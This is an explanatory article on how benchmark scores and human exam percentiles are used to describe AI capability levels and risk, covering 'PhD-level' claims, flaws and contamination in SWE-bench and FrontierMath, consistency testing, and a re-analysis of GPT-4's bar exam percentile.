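# How benchmarks and exams are used to describe AI capability levels, and what those levels say about risk

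## What a claim about an AI's capability level asserts

People who build, sell or regulate artificial intelligence (AI) often describe a system by comparing it with a person at some stage of education or working life. They may say that a model works "at high-school level" or "at PhD level", or that it scores in the top tenth of candidates on a professional exam, as OpenAI reported of its model GPT-4 on a simulated bar exam in 2023. Most such descriptions concern large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from very large amounts of text and produce text in reply to requests. The descriptions are usually based on exams written for people or on sets of questions that researchers put together for machines. Companies and governments also use test results to judge how dangerous a model might be, so a phrase meant to convey progress can end up influencing a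 decision about safety.

### The stages of Murati and Altman

The best-known versions come from two executives of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. On 8 June 2024, Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, spoke to about 200 people at Dartmouth's engineering school (Golec 2024, *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Th'12 Shares Optimism for AI's Future*). Digital Trends quoted her as saying that GPT-3, the company's 2020 model, had "maybe toddler-level intelligence". She compared GPT-4, released in 2023, to a smart high-schooler and predicted "Ph.D. intelligence for specific tasks" in the next couple of years. When the moderator pressed her for a date, she answered "A year and a half, let's say", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO says AI could reach PhD level in certain fields*.

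Fourteen months later, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, offered journalists his own sequence on the eve of the launch of GPT-5, which Goldman (2025) covered in *OpenAI launches GPT-5, its most powerful AI yet*. He said GPT-3 had felt to him like talking to a high-school student and GPT-4 like talking to a college student. The BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'* quotes him as saying that GPT-5 was the first that felt like talking to "an expert in any topic, like a PhD-level expert".

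Murati compared GPT-3 to a toddler and GPT-4 to a high-school student, while Altman put the same models at high school and college level. Murati's forecast covered specific tasks, whereas Altman spoke of any topic. Altman was also describing how a conversation felt to him rather than reporting a test result.

Other company heads took up the wording or attacked it. Elon Musk had already called Grok, the chatbot of his company xAI, "better than PhD level in everything", as the BBC noted. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, dismissed talk of "PhD intelligences" as nonsense in September 2025. In remarks reported by Futurism, he said current systems had some capabilities at that level but were "not in general capable". By the autumn of 2026, the highest level under discussion had moved from "PhD level" to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested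 that people might one day date the creation of AGI to about the time of the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported his suggestion alongside the doubts of outside evaluators. OpenAI's definition of AGI, which Goldman quotes, refers to systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This standard is based on jobs, whereas "PhD level" is based on education.

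### Three things that "PhD level" can mean

In *OpenAI's Mira Murati has it all wrong*, Dartmouth student Will Elliott (2024) wished that the moderator had asked Murati what reaching PhD-level intelligence means. His own answer was that it apparently means a higher score on GPQA, a benchmark of 448 multiple-choice questions. A claim about an AI's level can mean at least three things. It can mean that the system answers questions written for people at that stage, that it scores as those people do, or that it can do their work.

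A level can describe the difficulty of a test's questions. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) calls Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, a "PhD-level benchmark". The label describes only the questions, because the best model the exam's creators tested at its launch in January 2025 answered only 8.3% of them correctly.

Comparing an AI's score with people's scores requires people who took the same test. In 2021 OpenAI's researchers compiled GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and wrote that a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every one, which puts the questions at or below middle-school level. They also gave a test to some children aged nine to twelve, who scored 60%, while the company's model scored 55%. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* retells the episode.

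Describing a model's level by an exam's intended candidates can understate its result. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a contest for high-school students. The year Mark Chen, now OpenAI's chief research officer, took it as a senior, nine of 8,586 entrants got a perfect score. A model with a perfect score on that exam could accurately be described as at "high-school level", based on the intended candidates, or as level with the top 0.1% of entrants, based on the results.

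Whether a system can do the work is a separate question. In Computational Complexity's *What is "PhD-Level Intelligence"?* (2025), computer scientist Lance Fortnow proposed a modest standard, the ability to understand a well-presented research paper or talk in one's field. He pointed to the oral exam in which doctoral candidates answer questions about papers they have been given to read. He questioned GPT-5 about two recent papers on Dijkstra's algorithm, a classic method for finding shortest paths, and judged that it would probably have passed. But a PhD also requires significant original research, and in September 2025 he thought models had mostly not achieved that. In October 2026 Mint reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had solved several hundred open problems in mathematics. On these two accounts, a model could pass the oral exam well before models produced such research.

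Company announcements tend to mix these meanings. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) uses the phrase "PhD‑level intelligence" in a passage about tone, where the company promises that the model will flatter users less and chat more like a helpful friend. The post also reports exam-type scores, including 94.6% on the 2025 AIME. On an internal benchmark of tasks from more than 40 occupations, it reports that GPT-5 was comparable to or better than experts in roughly half the cases. Altman's line about having a "team of Ph.D.-level experts in your pocket", which IEEE Spectrum reported, is closest to a promise about work, but the evidence readers are most likely to have seen beside it is a table of scores.

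### From a task to a level

Each step from a test to a judgement of risk adds an assumption. Evaluators score an AI on a task, compare the score with people's performance, assign a level, use that level to predict how the AI will perform in use, and then judge the risk.

The tasks usually come from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. In the benchmark GSM8K, each word problem is an item. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some "phenomenon". In GSM8K the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the correct answer. Nobody can observe the reasoning directly, so researchers use answers to the items as evidence of it.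 The items are a sample from a much larger set that the researchers could have written.

The choice of task assumes that the sample represents the ability. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about the ability that the test is named after. Bean and colleagues use the AIME as an example. Candidates may not use calculators, so the problem-setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, and a model's success on those problems would not predict how it handles larger numbers. This matters little if the test is named "high-school contest problems", but it leaves a gap in the evidence if the test is named "mathematical ability". In *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, Ananya quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell on the general point that an AI that surpasses humans on a benchmark named after a general ability has not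 necessarily surpassed them in that ability.

A model's score depends partly on how its answers are graded. An entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a researcher who tests whether a model can do maths by giving it 1,000 multiplications of three-digit numbers. The researcher could count the correct answers or average the distance between each answer and the right one. A model that was always wrong by one would score zero on the count and almost perfectly on the average. Under either rule, treating the score as a measure of ability assumes that it does not mainly reflect something else, such as the wording of the prompt or the model's memory of items in its training data. The entry distinguishes performance, which a test records, from competence, the underlying ability that people infer from it. A model can succeed by using a shortcut, and it can fail despite having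 the ability if the task makes some side demand, such as an awkward answer format.

A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same items, such as the 60% that the children scored. Comparing an AI's score with that baseline assumes that this is the right group of people and that they worked under comparable conditions. A less obvious assumption is that equal scores are evidence of equal abilities in a person and a machine. A reader of Fortnow's blog explained that oral exams work for doctoral students because people can't remember a great deal of material without understanding it. An examiner can therefore learn something about their understanding by testing recall. The link between recall and understanding needs separate evidence for a system with a very different memory.

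A capability level is a named stage or numbered step that summarises what a system can do, such as "college student" or "level 3" on a five-step scale. Human stages are convenient because people's abilities tend to occur together. Someone with a doctorate in physics can almost certainly do school algebra, follow a long instruction and notice when an answer is absurd, so a single word conveys a lot. When the same word is applied to a machine, people assume that it has the related abilities too unless somebody checks. According to Mint, AI tools were still notorious for miscounting the letter r in "strawberry" around the time when OpenAI's top model scored 700 out of 800 on the maths section of the SAT, the American college admission test. Hassabis objected to the phrase "PhD intelligences" on similar grounds, accepting the level for some capabilities but denying that it extended to the rest.

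### From a level to expected performance

Most people care about a system's level because of what they expect it to do for them, or to them, outside the test. A score's predictive validity is how well it forecasts performance or outcomes there. If a hospital chooses among several models by their marks on a medical licensing exam, the exam has predictive validity for this purpose if the models with higher marks also make fewer mistakes with the hospital's own patients and records. A hospital that relies on the exam assumes that the ranking would hold despite what the exam leaves out, such as vague requests, missing information, colleagues and weeks of follow-up. Tests often leave out long tasks. Another reader of Fortnow's post thought GPT-5 was as insightful as any good PhD student in a 30-minute conversation, but unable to stay with one problem for the months that a paper takes.

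Psychologists have long linked what a test means to what it can predict. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued in 1955 that an abstract ability gets its meaning from a "nomological network", which Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* explains as the lawful relationships that tie the ability to its measures and to the outcomes it should predict. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) applies the idea to language models. On this account, researchers who say that a model can "reason" should state how reasoning relates to other capabilities and check whether results show those relationships. The approach is attractive partly because it leaves open whether anything inside the model corresponds to "reasoning".

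### Capability and risk

A system's capability is what it can do, while its risk is how likely and how large the harm that could result from its use is. A model has the same capability whether it runs on a secure server with ten vetted users or is free for anyone to download, but the risk is different.

For deliberate misuse to cause harm, somebody has to attempt the harm, get the system to cooperate, gain something from it that they could not have got otherwise, and complete the remaining steps. If the probabilities of these four events are *p*₁ to *p*₄, each given that the earlier ones have happened, and *H* is the size of the harm, the expected harm from one potential attacker is *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *H*. An account like this, with explicit steps and estimates, is called a risk model. A capability test bears most directly on *p*₃. Doubling *p*₃ doubles the product if nothing else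 changes, but the test result alone does not establish whether the product was negligible or alarming to begin with.

Some other kinds of study come closer to measuring the remaining terms. Uplift is how much better people do with an AI system than with other resources, such as the internet. If 30 of 100 novices completed a laboratory procedure with a search engine and 45 of 100 similar novices completed it with a model, the uplift would be 15 percentage points. Propensity is how readily a system does something it can do. Two models may both be able to write a convincing fraudulent email, but one may comply with every request and the other with one in a thousand.

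A capability threshold links test results to decisions by setting the level of dangerous ability at which a developer or regulator requires added safeguards. OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology, for example, is the point at which a model could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. When it launched GPT-5, OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model's reasoning version could do this, but that it was treating that version as High and switching on the required safeguards as a precaution. The threshold is partly about uplift, because it refers to what a novice could achieve with help, and a company may have to act before anyone has measured that uplift.

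That timing largely explains why capability tests come early in risk assessment. A developer can run one before release, when there are no users to observe and no incidents to count. Benchmarks are also easier to run than uplift studies, which need recruits, supervision and sometimes a laboratory. Evaluators need only a computer and a scoring program, and they can reuse the same items on the next model. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from NIST, the US government's standards institute, recommends such tests to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but cautions that they cannot meet every aim of an evaluation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives similar advice in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the joint guidance of nine countries and the European Union, which treats automated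 tests as particularly valuable for a baseline or for screening, alongside periodic human review.

Evaluators can use capability tests for screening. If a model cannot supply any useful part of a dangerous task, they can spend less effort on whether it would agree to help and on who might ask. Screening depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a model's best performance, because a low score after a poor prompt may only reflect the prompt. The test must also cover the part of the task that matters. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automating a test can lead evaluators to measure whatever a machine can easily score instead of the ability they set out to measure.

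## How a benchmark score is produced and what distorts it

To produce a benchmark score, someone has to choose the items, write the prompt, decide which tools the model may use and how many tries it gets, mark the answers and average the marks. Different choices at any of these steps can change the same model's score.

### Choosing the items

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of programming ability, consists of software bugs that people have already fixed. The researchers who made the original SWE-bench in 2023 took the bugs from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of the bug and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code to fix the bug. A program then runs tests that the model has not seen. Some of them fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed, while others check that the change has broken nothing else. According to OpenAI's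 *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), many of the original tasks had vague descriptions or unfair tests, so the company had engineers review 1,699 of them and kept 500. Removing flawed tasks tends to raise scores, because even a model that programs well fails a task that is impossible.

Evaluators then drop the tasks that won't run on their machines. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains why Epoch, a research institute that runs its own tests of leading models, uses 484 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The effect is usually tiny. Removing Epoch's 16 excluded tasks would change GPT-5 mini's score on one leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%. In the worst case, a model that solved every task except those 16 would gain 3.2 points.

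### The test set-up

The test set-up is everything around the model during a test: the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts, the time or token budget, and the software that connects them, which engineers often call the harness or scaffold. (Tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes.) FrontierMath, for example, tests models on original mathematics problems that typically take a specialist several hours. Under the rules in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model may reason at length and run Python code for up to 30 seconds at a time. After 660,000 tokens the model must submit an answer in its next message, and at one million the session ends. A missing answer scores zero, even if the model would have solved the problem with more tokens.

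Small instructions can also affect the score. In its SWE-bench runs, Epoch tells the model not to modify the tests, because the original project's tests determine the score. Without that warning, a model might sensibly rename a function while tidying the code, then fail because the tests use the old name. Epoch also cuts off network access and deletes the part of the project's history that contains the human-written fix, so the model can't look it up.

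In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded its SWE-bench scaffold, computing environment and token limits, then reran key models on the same tasks. Their scores rose significantly. Because Epoch changed all three at once, nobody can attribute the gain to any one of them. Epoch's default graph now leaves out the older results. This is sensible, because anyone who compared an old model's score from before the upgrade with a new model's score from after it would have credited the new model with some of the gain from the upgrade.

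The right set-up depends on the purpose of the test. It makes sense to give all models the same simple tools when comparing them, but testers who want to find out what a model can do at its best should use the tools that suit it. Epoch does some of both. Its standard scaffold is a simple loop in which the model takes an action and sees the result, but it also publishes scores obtained with Claude Code and Codex, the programming products of Anthropic and OpenAI.

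### Attempts, marking and averaging

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model can answer a question correctly once and get it wrong the next time. The usual score, pass@1, is the share of questions the model answers correctly on a single attempt. Under pass@k, a model gets credit for a question if at least one of k attempts succeeds, and under pass^k only if all k succeed. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. A model with a 50% chance of answering each question correctly would score about 50% on pass@1, 94% on pass@4 and 6% on pass^4.

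Testers can give a model several attempts at a question and count it as solved if any attempt is correct. This is reasonable when somebody can easily identify the right answer, as when a programmer runs each proposed fix. It overstates how well the model will perform for users who ask once and trust the answer. Testers can also let a model answer many times and submit its most common answer, which often scores higher than a single attempt.

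The answer format also affects the score. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that knows 80% of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 85%. FrontierMath makes guessing much harder by requiring an exact mathematical object, often a whole number or a formula, which a program can check. Programs are much worse at marking a report or a design. For GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, OpenAI has trained reviewers grade each piece of work as a whole, and it concedes that this takes a lot of resources.

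The averaging method determines how much each kind of question counts. FrontierMath now has 295 problems in its first three tiers and 43 in the much harder Tier 4. If a model solves 90% of the easier group and 40% of Tier 4, its average over all 338 problems is about 84%, but the average of the two group scores is 65%.

### Sampling error

Even when evaluators fix all these choices, luck remains, because a different sample of items would have produced a somewhat different score. If a model would answer a proportion p of all possible items correctly and the test contains n of them, the typical size of the error, called the standard error, is

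√(p(1 − p)/n).

GPQA Diamond, the part of GPQA that developers usually report, has 198 questions. For a model that scores 90%, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/198), or about 2.1 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors on either side, so it runs from about 86% to 94%. Running the test many times and averaging reduces the error that comes from randomness in the model's answers, but not the error that comes from having only 198 questions.

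Suppose one model scores 94% and another 96%, or 186 correct answers against 190. The standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points, which is larger than the two-point gap, so the scores do not establish which model is better. An unpaired comparison would need about 900 questions for a gap of that size to be statistically significant.

Evaluators can get more out of the same data by pairing the two models' answers to each question. Only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong help to separate them. In the best case for the higher scorer, it got everything right that the other did, plus four more. But if the models were equally good, all four disagreements would still favor the same model one time in eight, so even this case is weak evidence of a new leader.

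Epoch AI checked whether developers exaggerate their GPQA Diamond results by comparing the published scores of eight models with its own runs. Each was a leading model from a different developer, released between 2023 and 2025. None of the differences was statistically significant. The largest gap in a developer's favour was 2.8 points, for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. OpenAI reported 85.7% for GPT-5, and Epoch measured 84.5%. Mistral Large's published score, which came from an outside evaluator that the company endorsed, was 2.7 points lower than Epoch's.

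This is decent evidence against gross inflation, but it can't rule out modest inflation. The standard errors of Epoch's scores ranged from 2 to 3.2 points, so a developer would have had to overstate its result by about four to six points to fail the check. Six of the eight published scores were higher than Epoch's, though mostly by less than two points. Comparing two runs also won't reveal a fault they share, such as a wrong answer key or a model that saw the questions in training.

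### Faulty items

In early 2026 OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had itself cleaned up. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks, out of 500, that OpenAI's model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 82 tasks, which is 59.4% of those reviewed and 16.4% of the full benchmark. The 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that were hard to solve, and tasks with unfair tests are bound to be more common among those.

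In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of the solution that could not be inferred from the task description. For example, one task's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a correct repair that names the function differently fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that the description never requested. In one such task, the original repair fixed three faults, and the tests check all three even though the description mentions only one.

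If no model could fairly solve any of the 82 tasks, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%. The best published score had risen slowly over the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%, at least partly because models were running out of solvable tasks. This may have looked like a slowdown in AI progress. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro.

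It later withdrew that recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro as suspect. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement, confirming 200 as broken (27.4% of the public set). Engineers reviewed the same flagged tasks in parallel, five to a task, and judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI's final estimate was about 30%.

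Frontier models' scores on those 731 tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If every broken task were impossible, no model could have passed more than about 73%. Models must therefore have passed some of the broken tasks, and the engineers found tests that checked so little that an incomplete repair would pass. This was the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark. Models can also pass an unfair test by guessing or remembering the missing requirement. Faulty tasks can thus raise or lower a score, and the net error is hard to work out even after an audit.

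Errors in the answer key can distort scores on mathematics benchmarks. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch released a corrected version in June, with 135 problems changed and 12 removed, together 42% of the original 350. Expert mathematicians had written and vetted all of the originals. A typical problem takes a specialist hours to solve and hours to check, so a wrong answer can go unnoticed for a long time.

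Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board after the correction, while the ranking of the models stayed broadly the same. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) said the new version showed a significant increase in AI's mathematical capabilities. Part of that increase came from the correction itself, because correct answers that had been marked wrong now counted. Errors of this kind affect comparisons between models relatively little, since all the models lose points on the same items, but they matter more when the percentage is read as a level of capability.

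Humanity's Last Exam, the set of expert-written questions, has also needed repairs. Scale AI, the data company that built it with the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, settled on the final 2,500 questions after getting feedback from outside researchers and removing questions whose answers a model could find by searching. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) cites a later project, HLE-Verified, that set out to verify and revise the exam systematically.

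### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Developers train models on large amounts of public text and code, and benchmark makers often take their items from the same sources. A model trained on an item may recall the answer instead of working it out, and its score then overstates how well it would do on new problems.

OpenAI first suspected contamination in SWE-bench Verified when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One of them required a setting called `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly ask for. The model wrote in its reasoning that this setting was probably added in version 4.1 or 4.2 of the software, which it had evidently learned from the project's public release notes.

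OpenAI then searched for contamination more systematically. It gave GPT-5 the details of each task, including the human repair, and had it question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for up to 15 turns, varying its approach to draw out what they remembered. Another model rated how much task-specific information they revealed. For the strongest cases, OpenAI also checked that GPT-5's questions had not given the answer away. All three models had memorised at least some of the material. Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview reproduced details of a task's description and repair word for word when given only the task's identification number. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from another repair.

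This kind of probing can prove that a model has seen an item, but not that it hasn't, because a model may be helped by a memory it can't recite. Probing also doesn't show how many points the memory was worth. Evaluators can estimate that by comparing scores on public items with scores on private items of equal difficulty. Scale Labs describes a private set of questions for Humanity's Last Exam that serves this purpose. If a model does much better on the public questions, its developer probably trained on them, deliberately or not.

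Benchmark makers also try to keep their items out of training data. They can put the files behind a password, or add a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that lets developers find and remove the file when they assemble their data. Canary strings work only if developers cooperate. Keeping the problems private is more dependable, but it makes mistakes harder for outsiders to find. All but 12 of the FrontierMath problems are private, so hardly anyone outside Epoch could have noticed the faulty ones. One exception is OpenAI, which funded the benchmark and can see some problems that its competitors cannot.

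Private items can still lose their value through repeated use. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examined 26 benchmarks and compiled 57 ways a benchmark could mislead its users. One is that developers can run the benchmark as often as they like. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions of a model, and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of two points. If it releases the top scorer, the score it reports will on average be about three points higher than a typical version's.

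### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so near the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers dozens of academic and professional subjects, is saturated. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, give scores above 90% on MMLU as a reason for creating Humanity's Last Exam.

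Faulty questions make a benchmark saturate early. If a test has 100 questions and the answer key is wrong on five, those five account for at most an eighth of the points missed by a model that scores 60, but they could account for five of the six points missed by a model that scores 94. Any further gain may only mean that the model reproduces the mistakes in the key. Plateaus and small gains near the top of a benchmark are therefore poor evidence of whether AI is still improving.

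The usual remedy is a harder test, which starts the cycle again. Another is to keep the questions easy and demand more consistency.

### Consistency and Humanity's First Exam

A model could average 97% by always failing the same 3% of questions or by occasionally failing any of them. The difference matters to somebody who wants to leave the model unsupervised. In November 2026 Google DeepMind published a benchmark that addresses it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes this benchmark as a measure of the "reliability floor". The benchmark has 544 elementary prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them.

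The prompts come in 136 families, each with an original prompt and three variations that have different wording, objects or layout but the same underlying logic. Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that a model passes a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on all four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers. The models could not search the web or run code.

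The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt, but on average they passed 85.8% of families. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on single attempts and 92.4% of families. The weakest of the 18 models passed 18.6% of families. The stricter count also separates models with nearly identical single-attempt scores, widening the range among the top five from about two points to 12.

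If a model with 97% accuracy made its mistakes independently, it would get all 16 answers right in about 61% of families (0.97^16). If it always gave the same verdict on the same prompt, and the 3% of prompts it got wrong were scattered at random among the families, it would pass about 88.5% of families (0.97^4), because repeating a prompt would make no difference. The actual average of 85.8% is much closer to the second figure, so the mistakes must bunch together in particular prompts or families.

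Nearly all the wrong answers, about 3% of all answers, must fall in the roughly 14% of families that a leading model fails, so about one answer in five within those families is wrong. The models can usually do even these tasks, but not reliably, so the failures are not fixed blind spots. This fits the argument of Kelly and colleagues that a high single-attempt score hides a lack of consistency.

The researchers kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the 14% error rate does not show how often leading models get everyday questions wrong. They also wanted prompts on which a failure would look absurd, and began by collecting embarrassing examples from social media. Of the 544 prompts, 316 include an image, and 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception. A version with fewer images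 would probably have produced higher scores.

People also make mistakes on these questions. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters answered every original prompt correctly, but that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the leading models. Whether a person would pass more families than GPT-6.2 Astra depends on how people's mistakes cluster, and we can't tell that from a single attempt.

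Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, points out that small error rates compound over many steps in automated work. At 97% accuracy per step, a 23-step task would fail slightly more often than it succeeded. That calculation assumes independent errors, but the errors in these results don't follow that pattern. A long task could succeed much more often than the calculation suggests if the model handles each step consistently, while an otherwise easy task could fail because it includes one step the model often gets wrong.

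## How exam results are turned into human percentiles

A candidate at the 90th percentile of an exam has outscored 90% of some group of people, called the reference population. To give an AI system a percentile, researchers mark its answers, convert the marks to the exam's reporting scale, and look up what share of the reference population scored lower. Researchers can choose this group after the test, and the same answers can rank differently against a different group. The best-documented example is GPT-4's result on the American bar exam in 2023.

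### From marks to a scaled score

Law graduates in most of the United States have to pass a bar exam before they can practise. Many states use the Uniform Bar Exam, which takes 12 hours over two days and is worth 400 points. Half the points come from 200 multiple-choice questions. The other half come from six essay questions, worth 120 points in total, and two practical tasks, worth 80 in total, in which candidates draft a document such as a legal memo from a supplied file. States set their pass marks between 260 and 273.

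Two law professors, Daniel Martin Katz and Michael Bommarito, gave GPT-4 a simulated bar exam together with two employees of Casetext, a legal technology company. *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz et al., 2024) reports that the model answered 75.7% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 49.2% for an early version of ChatGPT and an average of 68% for students. OpenAI checked whether the questions were in the training data and reported that they were not.

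A scaled score makes results comparable when one year's paper is harder than another's. To convert the multiple-choice half, Eric Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, multiplied the number of correct answers by 190/200 and looked up the result on a chart that draws on official data. GPT-4 got 75.7% right, or about 151 answers, which becomes about 144 and then a scaled score of 158. Katz and colleagues report 157, so the model's total is 297 in their paper and 298 in his.

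For the written half, two of the researchers marked GPT-4's answers on a six-point scale, and it averaged 4.2 on both the essays and the practical tasks. That is 70% of the maximum, and they awarded the same share of the points, 84 out of 120 for the essays and 56 out of 80 for the practical tasks. States instead adjust the written scores so that the average and spread match those of the multiple-choice half, which makes the value of a 4.2 depend on how well the other candidates wrote. GPT-4's 140 points for written work are therefore an estimate that could be too high or too low.

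### How 297 points became the top 10%

OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and announced that it had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. Its technical report explained how it calculated most of the model's exam percentiles, but Martínez found no explanation for the bar exam figure. The likely source was a footnote in the March 2023 draft of the paper by Katz and colleagues, who used a percentile chart from a recent exam to put GPT-4's score at "approaching the 90th percentile".

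The claim became broader when others repeated it. Illinois Tech's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), a press release from Katz's university, extended it to legal work, announcing that an AI program could perform complex legal tasks "on par with or better than humans". A Reuters report by Karen Sloan kept to the exam, saying that AI could now outperform most law school graduates on it.

GPT-4's percentile on the bar exam warranted a closer look. It was about 80 points higher than that of its predecessor, GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 gained only 40 points on the LSAT, the law school admission test, and none on the writing section of the GRE, an admission test for graduate schools. The large gain on the bar exam was odd because half of that exam is writing.

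### Four groups of people, four percentiles

The National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the bar exam, does not publish percentiles. Until 2019 Illinois published them for its own, very similar exam, and unofficial estimates rely on those charts. On the February 2019 chart, a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile. But most people who take the exam in February are retaking it after failing in July. In February 2021, repeaters made up 426 of the 710 candidates in Illinois. The median on the February chart was about 264, compared with 282 in July. When Martínez looked up GPT-4's score on a July chart, he got about the 68th percentile.

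July candidates include repeaters too, around 23% of them nationally. Nobody publishes the distribution of first-timers' scores, so Martínez modelled it as a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, which is fully determined by its mean and its standard deviation. Official data gave him a mean of 143.8 for first-timers on the multiple-choice half. He took the standard deviation from the published scores of all July candidates. He does not print it, but his percentiles imply about 17.6 points. GPT-4's score of 158 then lies

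(158 − 143.8) / 17.6 ≈ 0.81

standard deviations above the mean. In a normal distribution about 79% of values fall below that point, so GPT-4 was at the 79th percentile of first-timers on multiple choice. The same calculation for its 140 points on the written half gives the 42nd.

For the whole exam, he doubled the mean to 287.6 and assumed that scores followed a normal curve, which let him estimate the standard deviation from New York's pass mark and pass rate. This put GPT-4 at the 62nd percentile. The assumptions are rough, but the result is not very sensitive to them. If the standard deviation were 30 points instead of the roughly 35 that his figures imply, GPT-4 would be at the 64th percentile.

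To compare GPT-4 with people who had qualified as lawyers, Martínez removed everyone who scored below 270, the most common pass mark. In his model, 31% of first-time test-takers score below 270 and 62% score below GPT-4, so 31% pass but score below GPT-4. That group is 45% of the 69% who pass. His results table gives 45%, but his abstract gives 48%. The table's figure fits better, because his conversion chart puts a score of 300 at the 48th percentile.

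These are the estimates that Martínez gives for each group:

| Reference population | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates (Illinois) | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates (Illinois) | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates (modelled) | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed (modelled) | 45th | 69th | 15th |

GPT-4's percentile is much lower on the written half than on the total in every row. The 15th percentile figure is probably a little too low, because Martínez counted everyone with fewer than 135 points on the written half as having failed the exam. Some of those people actually pass because their multiple-choice marks make up for weak essays, as GPT-4's did.

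The right row depends on the claim. In a talk that Alexander (2024) covered in *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, Martínez argued for using first-time candidates, or those who passed if the percentile is meant to compare GPT-4 with actual lawyers. February candidates are probably not the best choice unless the claim is about people retaking the exam.

He also pointed out that the bar exam is pass/fail. A law graduate who needs 270 points to pass has little reason to study for 330. A high percentile on such an exam is therefore weaker evidence of superior ability than the same percentile on the LSAT, where candidates compete for law school places and every point can matter.

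### What held up and what didn't

Martínez repeated the multiple-choice test 50 times, using two prompts and five randomness settings, and got an average of 75.6%, practically the same as the original score. The randomness setting made no significant difference, but the prompt did once he varied it more. GPT-4 got 70.9% right when the prompt simply asked it to answer the question, and 79.5% when the prompt included sample questions and worked answers. Among first-time test-takers, those scores fall at the 64th and 87th percentiles, so the wording of the prompt mattered about as much as the choice of February or July candidates for comparison.

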